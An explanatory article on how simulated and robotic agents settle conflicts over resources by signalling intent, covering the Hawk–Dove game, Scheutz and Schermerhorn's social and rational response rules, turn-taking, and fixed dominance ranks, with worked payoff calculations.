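# Signalling intended actions to avoid conflict among artificial agents

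## Conflicts over a resource and what a signal of intent can change

Agents can settle who gets a resource without fighting by signalling what they intend to do. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them under its own control, such as an animal, a simulated forager, a delivery robot or a program that edits files. When two agents reach the same food item or doorway at once and only one can have it, each must press on or give way. A signal of intent is anything an agent shows or sends before acting that indicates to others what it is likely to do. Biologists studied these signals in animals first, and much of the theory for artificial agents comes from their work.

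An encounter of this kind is a conflict game, in which two or more agents want a resource that only one can have, and each chooses in every round to continue or leave. With two agents, a round has three outcomes. If both continue, they fight, and both lose something while neither gets the resource. A fight need not involve force. Two robots stuck face to face in a corridor are fighting in this sense, and they lose time and battery charge. If both leave, they lose little, but neither gets a resource that one of them could have used. If only one leaves, the other takes the resource. Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2003), in *The Role of Social Control Systems in Conflict Resolution*, treat one agent leaving in the first round as the best result, because each further round adds to the agents' losses without making the resource more valuable.

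How long a conflict lasts depends on each agent's propensity, the probability that it will continue in the next round. If two agents with propensities *p* and *q* decide independently, both continue with probability *pq*, and the conflict lasts 1/(1 − *pq*) rounds on average. This is about 1.3 rounds when both propensities are 0.5 and more than five when both are 0.9. Scheutz derives the same factor for the value of such a game in *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games*. Two agents that always continue will stop only when one of them is exhausted.

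### The Hawk–Dove game

The best-known model of such a conflict reduces all the rounds to a single choice. Biologists call it the Hawk–Dove game. It is also known as Snowdrift and as Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. The game grew out of a puzzle about animal fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked how natural selection could produce such restraint if it works on individuals and not for the good of the species. In recollections recorded for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith says that he invented the two-strategy game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, which accounts for the names Hawk and Dove.

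A Hawk attacks and goes on attacking until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove never attacks, and retreats from anyone who does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the payoffs in terms of *V*, the value of the resource, and *C*, the cost of injury. Take *V* = 100 and *C* = 200, the figures that Noble, in *Tough guys don't dance*, uses so that the resource is worth having but not worth a serious injury:

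| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk receives** | −50 | 100 |
| **Dove receives** | 0 | 50 |

The −50 comes from a fight between equals, in which each has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 200. Two Doves share the resource, or one of them gets it after harmless posturing, so each gets 50 on average.

Neither Hawks nor Doves can take over the population. A lone Hawk among Doves gets 100 at every meeting while the Doves average 50, so Hawks spread. A lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks average −50, so Doves spread. The lecture notes *Introduction to Game Theory* find the equilibrium by setting the two average payoffs equal. If a share *x* plays Hawk, a Hawk's expected payoff is −50*x* + 100(1 − *x*) and a Dove's is 50(1 − *x*). These are equal at *x* = ½, or *V*/*C* in general. The result is the same whether half the agents always play Hawk or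 every agent plays Hawk at random half the time.

At that point one meeting in four is a fight, and the average payoff is 25. Two agents gain a combined 100 when they don't fight and lose a combined 100 when they do, so a pair averages 50 per meeting and each agent averages 25. If agents never fought, a pair would gain 100 at every meeting and each agent would average 50.

Fighting therefore uses up half of what the agents could have had, and signalling could gain each agent at most 25 per meeting in this game. If displaying takes that much or more from each agent per meeting, signalling brings no net gain, even if it ends all fights.

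The 100 is the value of winning, *V*. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) points out that the value of winning a food item is the effort the loser must put into finding another like it, not the energy the item contains. Where food is abundant, *V* is small, so there is little reason to fight, with or without signals.

In the standard game, once the harm from injury (*C*) exceeds the value of the resource (*V*), signalling matters less as fights become more dangerous, because the risk of injury itself deters more agents from attacking. The loss per agent is *V*²/2*C*. For a resource worth 100, raising *C* from 200 to 1,000 reduces this loss from 25 to 5. At the higher figure, only a tenth of the agents attack and one meeting in a hundred is a fight.

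But that conclusion assumes that two Doves never waste the resource, and in many conflicts they do. If both agents walk away from the food, nobody eats it. If the bottom right-hand cell is changed from 50 to 0 and the injury cost is 200, two-thirds of the agents attack, four meetings in nine are fights, one in nine ends with both agents leaving, and the average payoff is zero. Raising the injury cost to 1,000 cuts fights to about 3 per cent of meetings, but both agents now leave in two-thirds of meetings and the average payoff is still zero. In this version, signalling could gain the full 50 at either injury cost, because it could prevent both fights and abandoned resources.

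The game already has an equilibrium that everybody would prefer to a fight, in which one agent plays Hawk and the other Dove. Neither can do better by switching alone, and over many such meetings they average 50. But two strangers who are alike in every respect have no way to know which of them is to play Hawk. Maynard Smith remarks that rational beings would toss a coin and the loser would retreat at once. He shows that any difference both contestants can recognise, such as which of them arrived first, will work in place of the coin toss, even if it has no bearing on who would win a fight.

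A signal of intent can supply such a difference where circumstances offer none. Take two agents with propensities of 0.7 and 0.4. If they ignore each other, both continue in 28 per cent of first rounds and both leave in 18 per cent, so exactly one yields in the remaining 54 per cent. If each displays its number and both follow a rule under which the lower one leaves, exactly one yields in every first round. In this example the signal has an effect only through the response rule, the rule by which an agent changes its own choice after seeing another's signal.

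### What an agent can signal, and what backs it

Before a conflict, agents can reveal their strength, a propensity, a chosen action or a full plan. Strength is the ability to win a fight. It affects what an agent is likely to do, but a strong agent may not intend to fight. A propensity is the probability of an action, such as a 70 per cent chance of continuing, and it leaves the choice open. A chosen action is definite, such as going through the door now or waiting. A full plan lists a sequence of actions, such as a robot's path across a room, so that others can spot a clash well before it happens. However, a plan takes longer to send and becomes outdated when circumstances change.

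Signals also differ in what, if anything, makes them credible. An unfakeable signal is physically tied to what it shows, so a weak or unwilling agent cannot produce it. A costly signal can be faked, but it is meant to demand so much of the sender that faking is not worthwhile. Cheap talk takes no resources to send and binds nobody. A binding commitment removes the sender's other options, as when a driver in a game of Chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window in view of the opponent.

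Maynard Smith and Price give an odd example of a signal that cannot be faked. Male elephants periodically enter *musth*, a state of heightened aggression in which a dark fluid runs from glands down the face, and other elephants keep away from them. Cheap talk, by contrast, is easy to fake, and a signal that overstates what its sender will do is a bluff. Maynard Smith observes that if the agent that announced it would persist for less time always had to retreat, the only rational announcement would be to persist for ever. Biologists have long disputed whether threats can stay honest when agents have this incentive to exaggerate.

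### Animal displays and intention movements

Animals that settle contests at a distance inspired the models. Red deer stags compete for groups of females, and the weaker stag usually retreats after roaring or a parallel walk, in which the rivals pace side by side, unless the two are closely matched. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* cites field studies in which roaring settled about half of the contests, and in which about 6 per cent of the stags that fought in the rut suffered a permanent injury each year. That injury rate is modest, though not negligible, for animals that weigh about 330 pounds and have pointed antlers.

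The roar seems to work because part of it is hard to fake. *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency* reports that, in other playback experiments, wild stags reacted more strongly to roars altered to have lower formants, the resonances that indicate a larger body. The paper's own playbacks varied the pitch instead and found no effect, though they tested fairly few stags. A roar is therefore mainly evidence of size, and only indirectly of what the stag intends to do.

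Mantis shrimps, small crustaceans with claws powerful enough to kill one another, compete for cavities in coral reefs. A resident often drives off an intruder by spreading its claws. Franklin, Marshall and Lewis (2016), in *Multimodal signals*, describe the coloured patch that this threat display exposes. They found by experiment that the animals use both colour and chemical cues in these contests. The display can be a bluff. A shrimp that has just moulted has a soft shell and would lose a fight, but Noble notes that its threat sometimes succeeds.

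Field crickets come closest to displaying strength and willingness separately. Scheutz and Schermerhorn describe how males lash each other's antennae, which biologists take as a sign of readiness to fight, and spread their mandibles, which biologists take as a sign of fighting ability. A male that lashes much more slowly than his opponent is likely to back down. Male cuttlefish send a similar signal with the darkness of their faces. The paler animal tends to retreat, and two dark faces lead to a fight. Such a signal nearly displays the animal's propensity to fight, and Scheutz and Schermerhorn gave their simulated agents this kind of display.

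Some displays are less informative. Maynard Smith cites a study of Siamese fighting fish in which eventual winners and losers showed no consistent difference in behaviour until near the end of the contest.

A long-standing idea in biology is that threat displays evolved from intention movements, which are movements that necessarily come before an action. A dog, for example, has to bare its teeth in order to bite. An opponent that notices the teeth can leave before the bite, and over generations baring the teeth may become a threat in itself. The idea is also attractive for artificial agents because it needs no separate channel for messages. Noble simulated it by placing each animal on a scale from fleeing to attacking. Both contestants start in the middle and need at least four time steps to reach either end, so each has a chance to see which way the other is heading and respond.

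### Why researchers simulate

Noble's model is an agent-based simulation, a computer program in which many agents, each with its own state and rule of behaviour, meet one another. The program records what happens to them. The researcher specifies the agents and their environment, then observes the resulting population.

Research on this subject used computers from the start. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies, including a Hawk, a timid "Mouse" and a "Retaliator" that fights back only when attacked, and ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. A win earned 60 points and a serious injury lost 100. Hawks facing Hawks averaged −19.5, while a Mouse facing a Hawk averaged +19.5, largely because it saved time and energy by running away. Maynard Smith and Price used these averages to reason about which strategies would spread in a population, whereas a modern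 simulation models the population directly. The program in *Introduction to Game Theory* starts with 20 Hawks among 200 players, a resource worth *V* = 2 and an injury that subtracts *C* = 3. At each step, one randomly chosen player compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy if that payoff is higher. The share of Hawks rises to around two-thirds, which is *V*/*C*, and settles there.

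Simulations are useful for studying aspects of conflict that simple algebra leaves out. An agent that has just been through a long fight has less energy for its next one, and may starve before it meets anyone. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) extends the Hawk–Dove game to animals that watch others fight and then treat the contestants differently. Encounters can also unfold over many steps, but Noble complains that game-theoretic models of threats rarely allow more than two, an exchange of signals followed by a choice.

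The composition of the population also changes, so a strategy that wins single encounters can lose its advantage over generations. Scheutz gives an example with two kinds of forager. One continues a conflict with probability 0.5, while the other always continues and also seeks out its own kind. At first, the agents that always continue do better and have more offspring, because they win their conflicts with the others. As their numbers grow, they increasingly meet one another, and those conflicts end only when one side has exhausted its energy.

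This realism requires the builders of an agent-based simulation to choose many numbers. Maynard Smith and Price's simulation favoured limited fighting when a dangerous blow had a 10 per cent chance of causing serious injury, but they noted that at 90 per cent, striking first would be advantageous and Hawk would become the stable strategy. Builders therefore have to vary these numbers to find the range of conditions in which a result holds.

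Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2004) studied signals directly in *The Role of Signaling Action Tendencies in Conflict Resolution*. Their agents compete for food in order to survive and reproduce, and display their "action tendencies", or propensities, when they meet. Agents generally benefited from taking an opponent's display into account, but there were exceptions, particularly when opponents lied. In some of these cases, agents that left part of the decision to chance did better than agents whose choice followed entirely from the two displayed tendencies.

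## Choosing how an agent responds to another's displayed willingness to fight

An agent that sees another's displayed propensity to fight can adjust its own propensity slightly, or it can base its response entirely on how the two compare. To compare these rules, a designer has to know what a conflict is worth to each agent at any pair of propensities. Scheutz and Schermerhorn calculate this by treating the conflict as a stopping game, a game played in rounds until a player quits.

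### The conflict as a stopping game

In each round, both agents choose at the same time whether to keep fighting for the prize or leave. Leaving takes effort but gives an agent a chance to find another resource elsewhere.

That effort can be considerable. In the simulations that Scheutz ran for his 2006 paper, the prize is worth 800 units of energy and a round of fighting costs 50, but leaving costs 350, because the loser has to run at speed for five to ten time steps to get clear. The 2004 paper by Scheutz and Schermerhorn has smaller figures that are easier to work with. One agent's payoffs in a round are:

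| | Opponent continues | Opponent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent continues** | −50, then another round | 270 |
| **Agent leaves** | −90 | −90 |

The 270 already subtracts the 50 that the winner loses in the final round, so the prize is worth 320. The −90 is the gain from leaving minus the loss. Losses from earlier rounds add up, so an agent that wins after two rounds of fighting ends with 170 and its opponent with −190.

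Let *p* be the agent's propensity and *q* its opponent's (Scheutz writes *P*<sub>S</sub> and *P*<sub>O</sub>). In any round, the agent wins with probability *p*(1 − *q*), leaves with probability 1 − *p* and fights with probability *pq*. Its average payoff from that round alone, which Scheutz labels "Rest", is

Rest = 270·*p*(1 − *q*) − 90·(1 − *p*) − 50·*pq*

A fight leads to another round, so the agent can also expect whatever the remainder of the game is worth. The propensities stay the same and nothing can recover the energy already spent. The game ahead is therefore worth as much at the start of the fifth round as at the start of the first. Call this value *U*. Then

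*U* = Rest + *pq*·*U*, and so *U* = Rest / (1 − *pq*)

The formula multiplies the average payoff per round by the average number of rounds, 1/(1 − *pq*). It is undefined when both agents always continue, because 1 − *pq* is then zero. In the simulations, an agent that starts with 2,000 units of energy has enough for at most 40 rounds of such a fight.

Two of Scheutz's statements about this value seem to conflict. In 2006 he derives a utility that does not depend on the round, but in *The Utility of Adaptation vs. Signaling Action Tendencies* he calls it strictly decreasing, since agents lose utility in every extra round. Both are right if the first refers to the utility an agent can expect from now on, which stays constant, and the second to its total for the whole conflict, which drops by 50 with each round of fighting.

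One-round games are also much better for the pair if only one agent leaves. The pair then gets a total of 270 − 90 = 180. Each round of fighting beforehand reduces this total by 100, so after two such rounds the pair has made a loss. If both leave at once, they lose 180. The best outcomes for the pair are therefore the two in which one agent is certain to continue and the other is certain to leave. Scheutz describes these as two maxima of a single player's utility, but they are maxima of the combined payoff. The player that leaves gets −90, while the other gets 270.

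Scheutz's formulas add costs, so anyone reworking these numbers has to enter his 50 and 350 as negative numbers. One formula in the 2004 paper also gives 277 for a win, where the payoff matrix has 270. Using 277 would raise an agent's payoff by at most 7, which makes no substantive difference to the results.

### The social rule

Under the social rule, an agent raises its propensity when it exceeds the opponent's displayed one and lowers it when it is below. The new value is

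- 1 − (1 − *p*)·*q*/*p* if *p* is higher than *q*
- *p*²/*q* if *p* is lower than *q*

and the propensity stays the same if the two are equal. Scheutz writes the rule in a longer form and says that the propensity changes "by a factor" of a certain expression. The pseudo-code in the 2004 paper shows that the agent adds or subtracts this expression and does not multiply by it. The short form above follows from that.

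The rule can be stated using the ratio of the lower propensity to the higher one. The more willing agent multiplies its chance of *leaving* by this ratio, and the less willing agent multiplies its chance of *continuing* by it. With propensities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is two-thirds. The first agent's chance of leaving drops from 0.4 to about 0.27, which raises its propensity to about 0.73. The second agent's chance of continuing also drops from 0.4 to about 0.27. The adjustment grows with the difference between the displays, but no propensity can go above 1 or below 0.

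In this example, the chance that exactly one agent leaves in a given round rises from 0.52 to 0.61. The chance of a fight and the chance that both agents leave each fall from 0.24 to 0.20.

The improvement is smaller when the displays are close together, as they often are in Scheutz's simulations. He draws propensities from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a "spread" of 0.125. If that is the standard deviation, two random agents differ by about 0.14 on average. For a pair at 0.57 and 0.43, one adjustment raises the chance of a clean result from 51 to 56 per cent.

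The social rule makes fights more likely for some pairs. Scheutz and Schermerhorn mapped the probabilities in 2003 and found a small area where two agents that read each other's displays fight more often than two that ignore them. With the rule as given above, this happens when both propensities are low. At 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of a fight rises from 6 to 7 per cent, because reading the displays raises the first agent's willingness to fight more than it lowers the second's. But the chance that both abandon the resource falls from 56 to 40 per cent, so the pair is still better off. Scheutz and Schermerhorn note that their overall ranking, in which two readers do best and two non-readers worst, assumes that propensities are spread over the whole range. A population concentrated in one part of it could favour agents that ignore displays.

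### From repeated adjustment to the rational rule

An agent can apply the social rule more than once before it acts. In the 2004 paper, Scheutz and Schermerhorn call an agent that does so *m* times "*m*-social". An agent that ignores displays is 0-social. At each step, the agent compares its latest adjusted propensity with the opponent's original display. The agents exchange no further signals, so extra applications require only more computation.

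As *m* grows, the higher propensity approaches 1 and the lower one approaches 0. In the limit, each agent follows the rational rule, continuing if its propensity is higher than its opponent's and leaving otherwise. "Rational" is Scheutz's label, and he does not claim that the rule maximises an agent's payoff. If the displays differ and both agents follow the rule, the conflict always ends in the first round. The rule also works for three or more agents if each compares itself with the highest of the others' displays, as long as no two agents tie for the highest display.

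Applying the formula for *U* to propensities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives these results, with both agents following the same rule:

| Times applied | Adjusted propensities | Exactly one leaves | Both continue | Both leave | Payoff to the 0.6 agent | Payoff to the 0.4 agent | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 52% | 24% | 24% | 64.7 | −30.0 | 34.7 |
| 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 61% | 20% | 20% | 138.5 | −70.3 | 68.2 |
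| 2 | 0.85 and 0.12 | 77% | 10% | 13% | 206.1 | −88.7 | 117.4 |
| 3 | 0.93 and 0.02 | 91% | 2% | 7% | 243.8 | −90.5 | 153.3 |
| Rational rule | 1 and 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 270.0 | −90.0 | 180.0 |

(The percentages are for a single round, and the payoffs are for the whole conflict.)

Three applications are enough to get most of the benefit here. The yielding agent becomes certain faster than the staying one because its ratio to the opponent's display is squared each time, going from 2/3 to 4/9 to 16/81. By the third application, fights are therefore rare, and in most of the remaining failures both agents leave.

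Despite these figures, there are reasons to stop short of the rational rule. Scheutz and Schermerhorn found that leaving something to chance is an advantage against liars. Agents may also misread displays. Suppose two agents have propensities of 0.52 and 0.50, and the less willing one misreads the other's display as 0.48. Under the rational rule, each believes itself the more willing, so they fight for as long as the mistake lasts. If each instead applies the social rule once, they fight in 28 per cent of rounds, compared with 26 per cent if they ignore the displays. The misreading therefore does little harm under the social rule, although the rule also has little benefit for a pair this evenly matched.

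Programmers should not copy the 2004 pseudo-code as printed, because it makes the agent with the higher number more likely to retreat. The code correctly raises a variable *P* when the agent's tendency exceeds the opponent's display, but then makes the agent *retreat* with probability *P*. A figure caption in the paper describes these numbers as probabilities of continuing, and Scheutz's 2006 paper is consistent with the caption. The reversal may be left over from earlier work. Scheutz recalls in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents* that his first signalling agents displayed their level of fear, in which case the agent with the higher number should retreat. Swapping the two actions makes the code match the other descriptions.

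### Who gains when one agent yields

In the example, signalling raises the pair's combined payoff from 35 to 68 after one adjustment, and to 180 under the rational rule. But the 0.4 agent's average payoff falls from −30 when both agents ignore the displays to −70 when each adjusts once, and to −90 under the rational rule. Without signals it had a real chance of winning, because the other agent left in 40 per cent of rounds, but the rational rule removes that chance.

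The 0.4 agent would not benefit from being the only one to pay attention to the displays. If it adjusts once and the 0.6 agent ignores the displays, the 0.4 agent averages −54 and the combined payoff barely changes. If only the 0.6 agent adjusts, it gets 113 and the 0.4 agent gets −56. In all these cases the 0.4 agent would have done better if no agent had read the displays, so it has an obvious motive to display a higher number.

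Scheutz and Schermerhorn see the yielding agent's position more favourably. In 2003, they argued that the less aggressive agent also benefits, though less than its opponent, because it sacrifices less in an encounter that it would probably lose. *Implicit Cooperation in Conflict Resolution for Simple Agents*, their paper on turn-taking, argues that leaving at once may require a large sacrifice, but still a smaller one than a long fight against an opponent that is very likely to continue.

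Whether this is true depends on how determined the opponent is. An agent that never gives up against an opponent that continues with probability *q* fights for 1/(1 − *q*) rounds on average, so under the 2004 payoffs it averages 320 − 50/(1 − *q*). Leaving at once gives −90. The two payoffs are equal when *q* is 36/41, or about 0.88, and an agent gains by yielding only when *q* is higher. The threshold is the same for an agent that continues only some of the time, whatever its own probability of continuing.

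The claim holds for propensities of 0.9 and 0.8, for example. If both agents ignore the displays, they fight in 72 per cent of rounds and the 0.8 agent averages −116. It loses 26 less by leaving at once, which also raises the combined payoff from −103 to 180. But if propensities follow the bell curve in Scheutz's simulations, 0.88 is about three standard deviations above the mean, so hardly any opponent in the starting population would be determined enough to make yielding worthwhile.

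Whether an agent should yield depends as much on what it loses by fighting or retreating as on its opponent. The 2003 analysis assumed that an agent loses much more from a round of fighting than from retreating, whereas in the 2004 and 2006 payoffs it loses more by leaving. If a round of fighting in the example lost the agent 200 instead of 50, with the same prize and the same −90 for leaving, the threshold would drop to 0.51. The 0.4 agent would then average −109 without signals, and would gain by yielding to a 0.6 opponent. The argument that yielding is worthwhile is therefore sound when a round of fighting is more damaging than retreat, but much weaker for the payoffs that Scheutz and Schermerhorn went on to use.

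An agent can still do better over its lifetime under the rational rule if it is sometimes the more willing one and sometimes the less willing one. If it has the higher number in half its meetings, and all of them are like the example, it averages 90 per meeting, compared with 17 if everyone ignores displays. An agent whose number is low all its life does not get its share of the wins.

### Ties

The rational rule fails when two agents display the same number. Neither number is higher, so both agents leave and get −90 each, for a combined −180 instead of the +180 the rule achieves in every other case. Two agents with propensities of 0.5 would do better to ignore the displays, averaging +13 each.

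The rational rule also stops being the limit of the social rule when the two propensities are equal. The social rule leaves equal propensities unchanged, so two *m*-social agents at 0.5 stay at 0.5 however many times they apply it. They keep an even chance of a clean result in each round, while the rational rule sets both propensities to 0. With the 2004 payoffs, falling back on the shared propensity is better than leaving if that propensity is below the 0.88 threshold. Above it, the agents are likely to get into a long fight.

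Numbers drawn at random from a continuous range almost never tie, which may be why Scheutz says little about ties. They become common if the display is coarse. If agents can show only ten levels, all equally frequent, one meeting in ten is a tie, and a pair following the rational rule averages 144 instead of 180. This is still far better than ignoring the signals, and a designer can recover most of the difference by having tied agents display new random numbers and compare again.

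Ties also arise when offspring inherit their parents' propensities. Schermerhorn and Scheutz predict an arms race in which agents with high propensities win more food under the rational rule and have more offspring, so the average rises until every agent has a propensity of 1. They say fights then continue until one agent is unable to go on.

That last step does not follow from the rational rule as they state it. Under that rule, an agent fights only if its number is *higher* than its opponent's, so two agents at 1 would both walk away from the food. Endless fights do follow from the 2004 pseudo-code as printed, because a tie sets *P* to 0 and a *P* of 0 means "fight". If the two actions are swapped, a tie makes both agents leave. In their experiment, offspring also inherited the number unchanged, so no family line could rise above the highest value among the founders. Many agents could still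 end up sharing that value and tying whenever they met. The population would suffer in either case, from exhaustion or from abandoned food, but a designer needs to know which to expect in order to prevent it.

### Comparison with the Nash equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Scheutz gives one for the conflict game in his 2006 paper, in which each agent's propensity makes the other indifferent between continuing and leaving. In his condition, the prize times the opponent's chance of leaving, minus the cost of one round, equals the value of leaving. With the 2004 payoffs and an opponent's propensity of *q*, this is

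320·(1 − *q*) − 50 = −90

The solution is *q* = 1.125, which is impossible for a probability. This happens because the condition counts only one round. In a single round, even a guaranteed fight (−50) is better than leaving (−90), so leaving is never the better choice, however aggressive the opponent is. But an agent that has just fought still has to either fight again or take the loss from leaving.

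When the later rounds are included, each agent is indifferent between continuing and leaving at the 0.88 threshold from above. If both continue with that probability in every round, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium of the whole game. The agents fight in 77 per cent of rounds, and the conflict lasts 4.4 rounds on average. Each ends up with an average of −90, the same as if it had left immediately, because the losses from fighting cancel the expected gain from the prize.

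The game has two better equilibria, in which one agent always continues and the other leaves at once. The agent that leaves cannot improve on −90, because if it stayed for one more round it would lose another 50 and still have to leave. Unless there is a tie, the rational rule selects one of these two equilibria according to the displayed numbers, which serve the same purpose as the coin toss in Maynard Smith's argument. The 0.4 agent can be worse off because of the rule and still have no reason to break it, since leaving is its best reply to an opponent that is certain to continue.

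Scheutz argues that the rational rule is superior because it guarantees one-round games, which he says is not so for "any of the Nash equilibria". The equilibrium at 0.88 does not guarantee them, but the two in which one agent leaves at once do. In his example, two agents each calculate from the other's display that continuing is worth more than leaving, so both continue and get stuck. This happens easily. With propensities of 0.6 and 0.4, looking one round ahead, the 0.4 agent expects 78 from continuing and the 0.6 agent expects 142, both far above −90. But two agents that fight for ever are not in equilibrium, since either could avoid further losses by leaving. Each treated the other's display as a forecast, which became wrong once the other decided to continue for certain. An agent that calculates its best reply to a display can therefore do much worse than one that only checks whose propensity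 is higher.

The rational rule also needs less information, since the two displayed numbers are enough. Scheutz assumes that the agents do not know the value of the prize or the costs, so they could not work out a best reply. The drawback is that the resource's value to each agent affects the result only if it affects the propensities. A hungry agent with a propensity of 0.4 yields to a well-fed one with 0.6, and yields again if they meet again with the same numbers. Scheutz calls the rule unfair for this reason and proposes a turn-taking rule that changes an agent's propensity after each win or loss.

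## Deciding who yields when the same agents meet again

Under the rational rule, the agent with the higher propensity wins every meeting with the same opponent. With the 2004 payoffs, that agent gains 2,700 over ten meetings while its opponent loses 900. In a group, the agent with the highest propensity beats every other agent, and the agent with the lowest never wins.

Agents that meet repeatedly have two other ways to decide who yields. They can take turns, which evens out the gains, or follow a fixed rank that decides who yields whatever the circumstances. A fixed rank is as unequal as the rational rule, but the agents no longer have to signal their intentions.

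### The turn-taking rule

If two agents take turns yielding, each averages 90 per meeting. One of them still leaves at once every time, so sharing fairly doesn't reduce the pair's total, and the agent that would always have yielded now does far better than it would without signals.

Scheutz produces this alternation with a rule that raises an agent's propensity after a loss and lowers it after a win. Let *m* be the agent's base propensity, the one it starts with, and *c* its current propensity. After a loss, the new value is

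- *c* + (1 − *c*)/2 if *c* is at least *m*
- 2*c* if *c* is at most *m*/2
- *m* + (2*c* − *m*)(1 − *m*)/2*m* if *c* is in between

After a win, it is

- *c*/2 if *c* is at most *m*
- *c* − (1 − *c*) if *c* is at least *m* + (1 − *m*)/2
- *m*/2 + *m*(*c* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) if *c* is in between

The third formula for losses turns values between *m*/2 and *m* into values between *m* and *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, but the paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − *m*)/2. If *m* is 0.6, the printed limit would be 0.2, which is lower than *m*.

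Any number of losses followed by the same number of wins returns an agent's propensity to its earlier value, so the propensity depends only on the agent's balance of wins and losses. An agent with *k* more wins than losses has a propensity of *m*/2<sup>*k*</sup>, and one with *k* more losses than wins has 1 − (1 − *m*)/2<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that starts at its base never reaches a value that needs either of the in-between formulas, so a programmer can leave them out.

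Two agents with base propensities of 0.6 and 0.5 that also follow the rational rule take turns winning. The 0.6 agent wins the first meeting and drops to 0.3, while the other rises to 0.75. The second agent therefore wins the next meeting, which returns them to 0.6 and 0.5, and the cycle repeats. Almost any pair alternates this way, because the winner of the first meeting drops to 0.5 or less and the loser rises to 0.5 or more.

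The exception that matters in practice is a pair of agents with the same base. Both leave, and if the rule counts leaving as a loss, their propensities rise equally and they tie again at every later meeting.

Turn-taking helps a little even when agents ignore displays. With propensities of 0.6 and 0.5, exactly one agent leaves in 50 per cent of rounds. When the previous result has moved the propensities apart to 0.75 and 0.3, the figure rises to 60 per cent. Schermerhorn and Scheutz introduced the idea in 2003 as the "2-turn taking rule" and stressed how little computation it takes. An agent needs to store only its base and its balance of wins and losses, and doesn't need to recognise other agents. In Scheutz's simulations, agents that combined turn-taking with attention to displays also outlived the other kinds.

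One weakness is that the rule counts wins regardless of their value, so an agent that has just won a scrap of food becomes less likely to win a large meal.

### Turn-taking among more than two agents

In a larger group, two agents that have each just lost to other agents may meet, and both are then due a win. Suppose their base propensities are 0.5 and 0.4, and their losses have raised these to 0.75 and 0.7. If they ignore displays, they fight in 52 per cent of rounds, compared with 20 per cent at their base propensities. The rational rule prevents the fight, but one of them has to lose twice in a row.

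Turn-taking can also leave one agent permanently subordinate to another. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have bases of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A meets B, B meets C, C meets A, and the sequence repeats. A beats B, which lowers A to 0.3 and raises B to 0.75. B then beats C, which raises C to 0.7, and C beats A. All three are now back at their bases, so the same results recur, and B loses to A every time even though each agent wins half its meetings.

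Scheutz claims that in a group of *n* agents, no agent's wins and losses can differ by more than *n*/2 + 1, with *n*/2 rounded down. He gives no proof, and the claim is false in general. Suppose four agents have bases of 0.9, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, so the limit would be 3. The 0.9 agent beats the other three and drops to 0.1125. The 0.11 agent then beats the 0.10 agent and returns to 0.11. When it meets the 0.9 agent again, it loses because 0.1125 is still higher, which leaves the 0.9 agent with four wins and no losses.

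The limit does hold if all the bases lie between one-third and two-thirds. An agent with a better balance of wins then always yields to one with a worse balance, and the bases determine who yields only when the balances are equal. About four in five of the agents in Scheutz's starting populations would fall in this range, if his "spread" is a standard deviation. When some bases lie outside it, there is still a limit, but it depends on how far apart the bases are. Even where Scheutz's limit holds, it is a weak guarantee for a large group, since one of 50 agents could still be 26 wins ahead.

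### Fixed rank

Under a fixed ranking, each agent continues when it meets one ranked below it and leaves when it meets one ranked above it. The agents don't have to display a propensity or track results, as long as each can identify the other. The order can be arbitrary. If a designer ranked robots by serial number, for example, robots that could read one another's numbers would not have to remember anything.

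Huang and Wu (2022), in *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies*, model a convention for the Hawk–Dove game in which each agent plays Hawk against lower-ranked agents and Dove against higher-ranked ones. The agents are identical apart from their names and meet in random pairs.

With the payoffs used earlier (*V* = 100 and *C* = 200), five agents that all follow the convention average 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 per meeting, from the top rank to the bottom. Without ranks or signals, each would average 25, so only the lowest-ranked agent is worse off under the convention. It cannot gain by breaking the convention alone, because playing Hawk against an opponent that is certain to play Hawk averages −50 instead of 0.

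Huang and Wu then limit how many others each agent can remember. An agent can have a separate response for each opponent it remembers, but must treat all the rest alike. Complete order needs no more than half of a full memory, because an agent can remember either those above it or those below it, whichever group is smaller, and play one move against that group and the other against everyone else. The top agent remembers nobody and always plays Hawk. In a group of five, the middle agent has to remember the most others, but only two. In a group of 50, no agent needs to remember more than 24.

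With less memory than this, some pairs have to play Hawk at random. If each of five agents can remember one other, the best arrangement under the convention is for everyone to remember the top agent and yield to it. Four of the ten pairs then avoid any risk of a fight, and the average payoff is 35, compared with 50 for a complete ranking. In a group of seven where each can remember two others, the best choice is to remember the top and bottom agents, which settles 11 of the 21 pairs. Huang and Wu found these arrangements by computer search in small groups and only conjecture that the pattern holds in larger ones.

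If each agent remembers only the top-ranked agent, a large group has far less protection from conflict. Among 50 agents, this would settle who yields in just 4 per cent of pairs, those that include the top agent.

The agents can do better if the order need not be linear. Five agents with one memory each can avoid every fight if the bottom three form a loop, in which the third dominates the fourth, the fourth the fifth, and the fifth the third. Each of these three remembers the one agent it should attack and yields to all others. Such loops are rare among animals, and Huang and Wu say their model does not explain why, but a designer of artificial agents could still use one.

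### When turn-taking evolves

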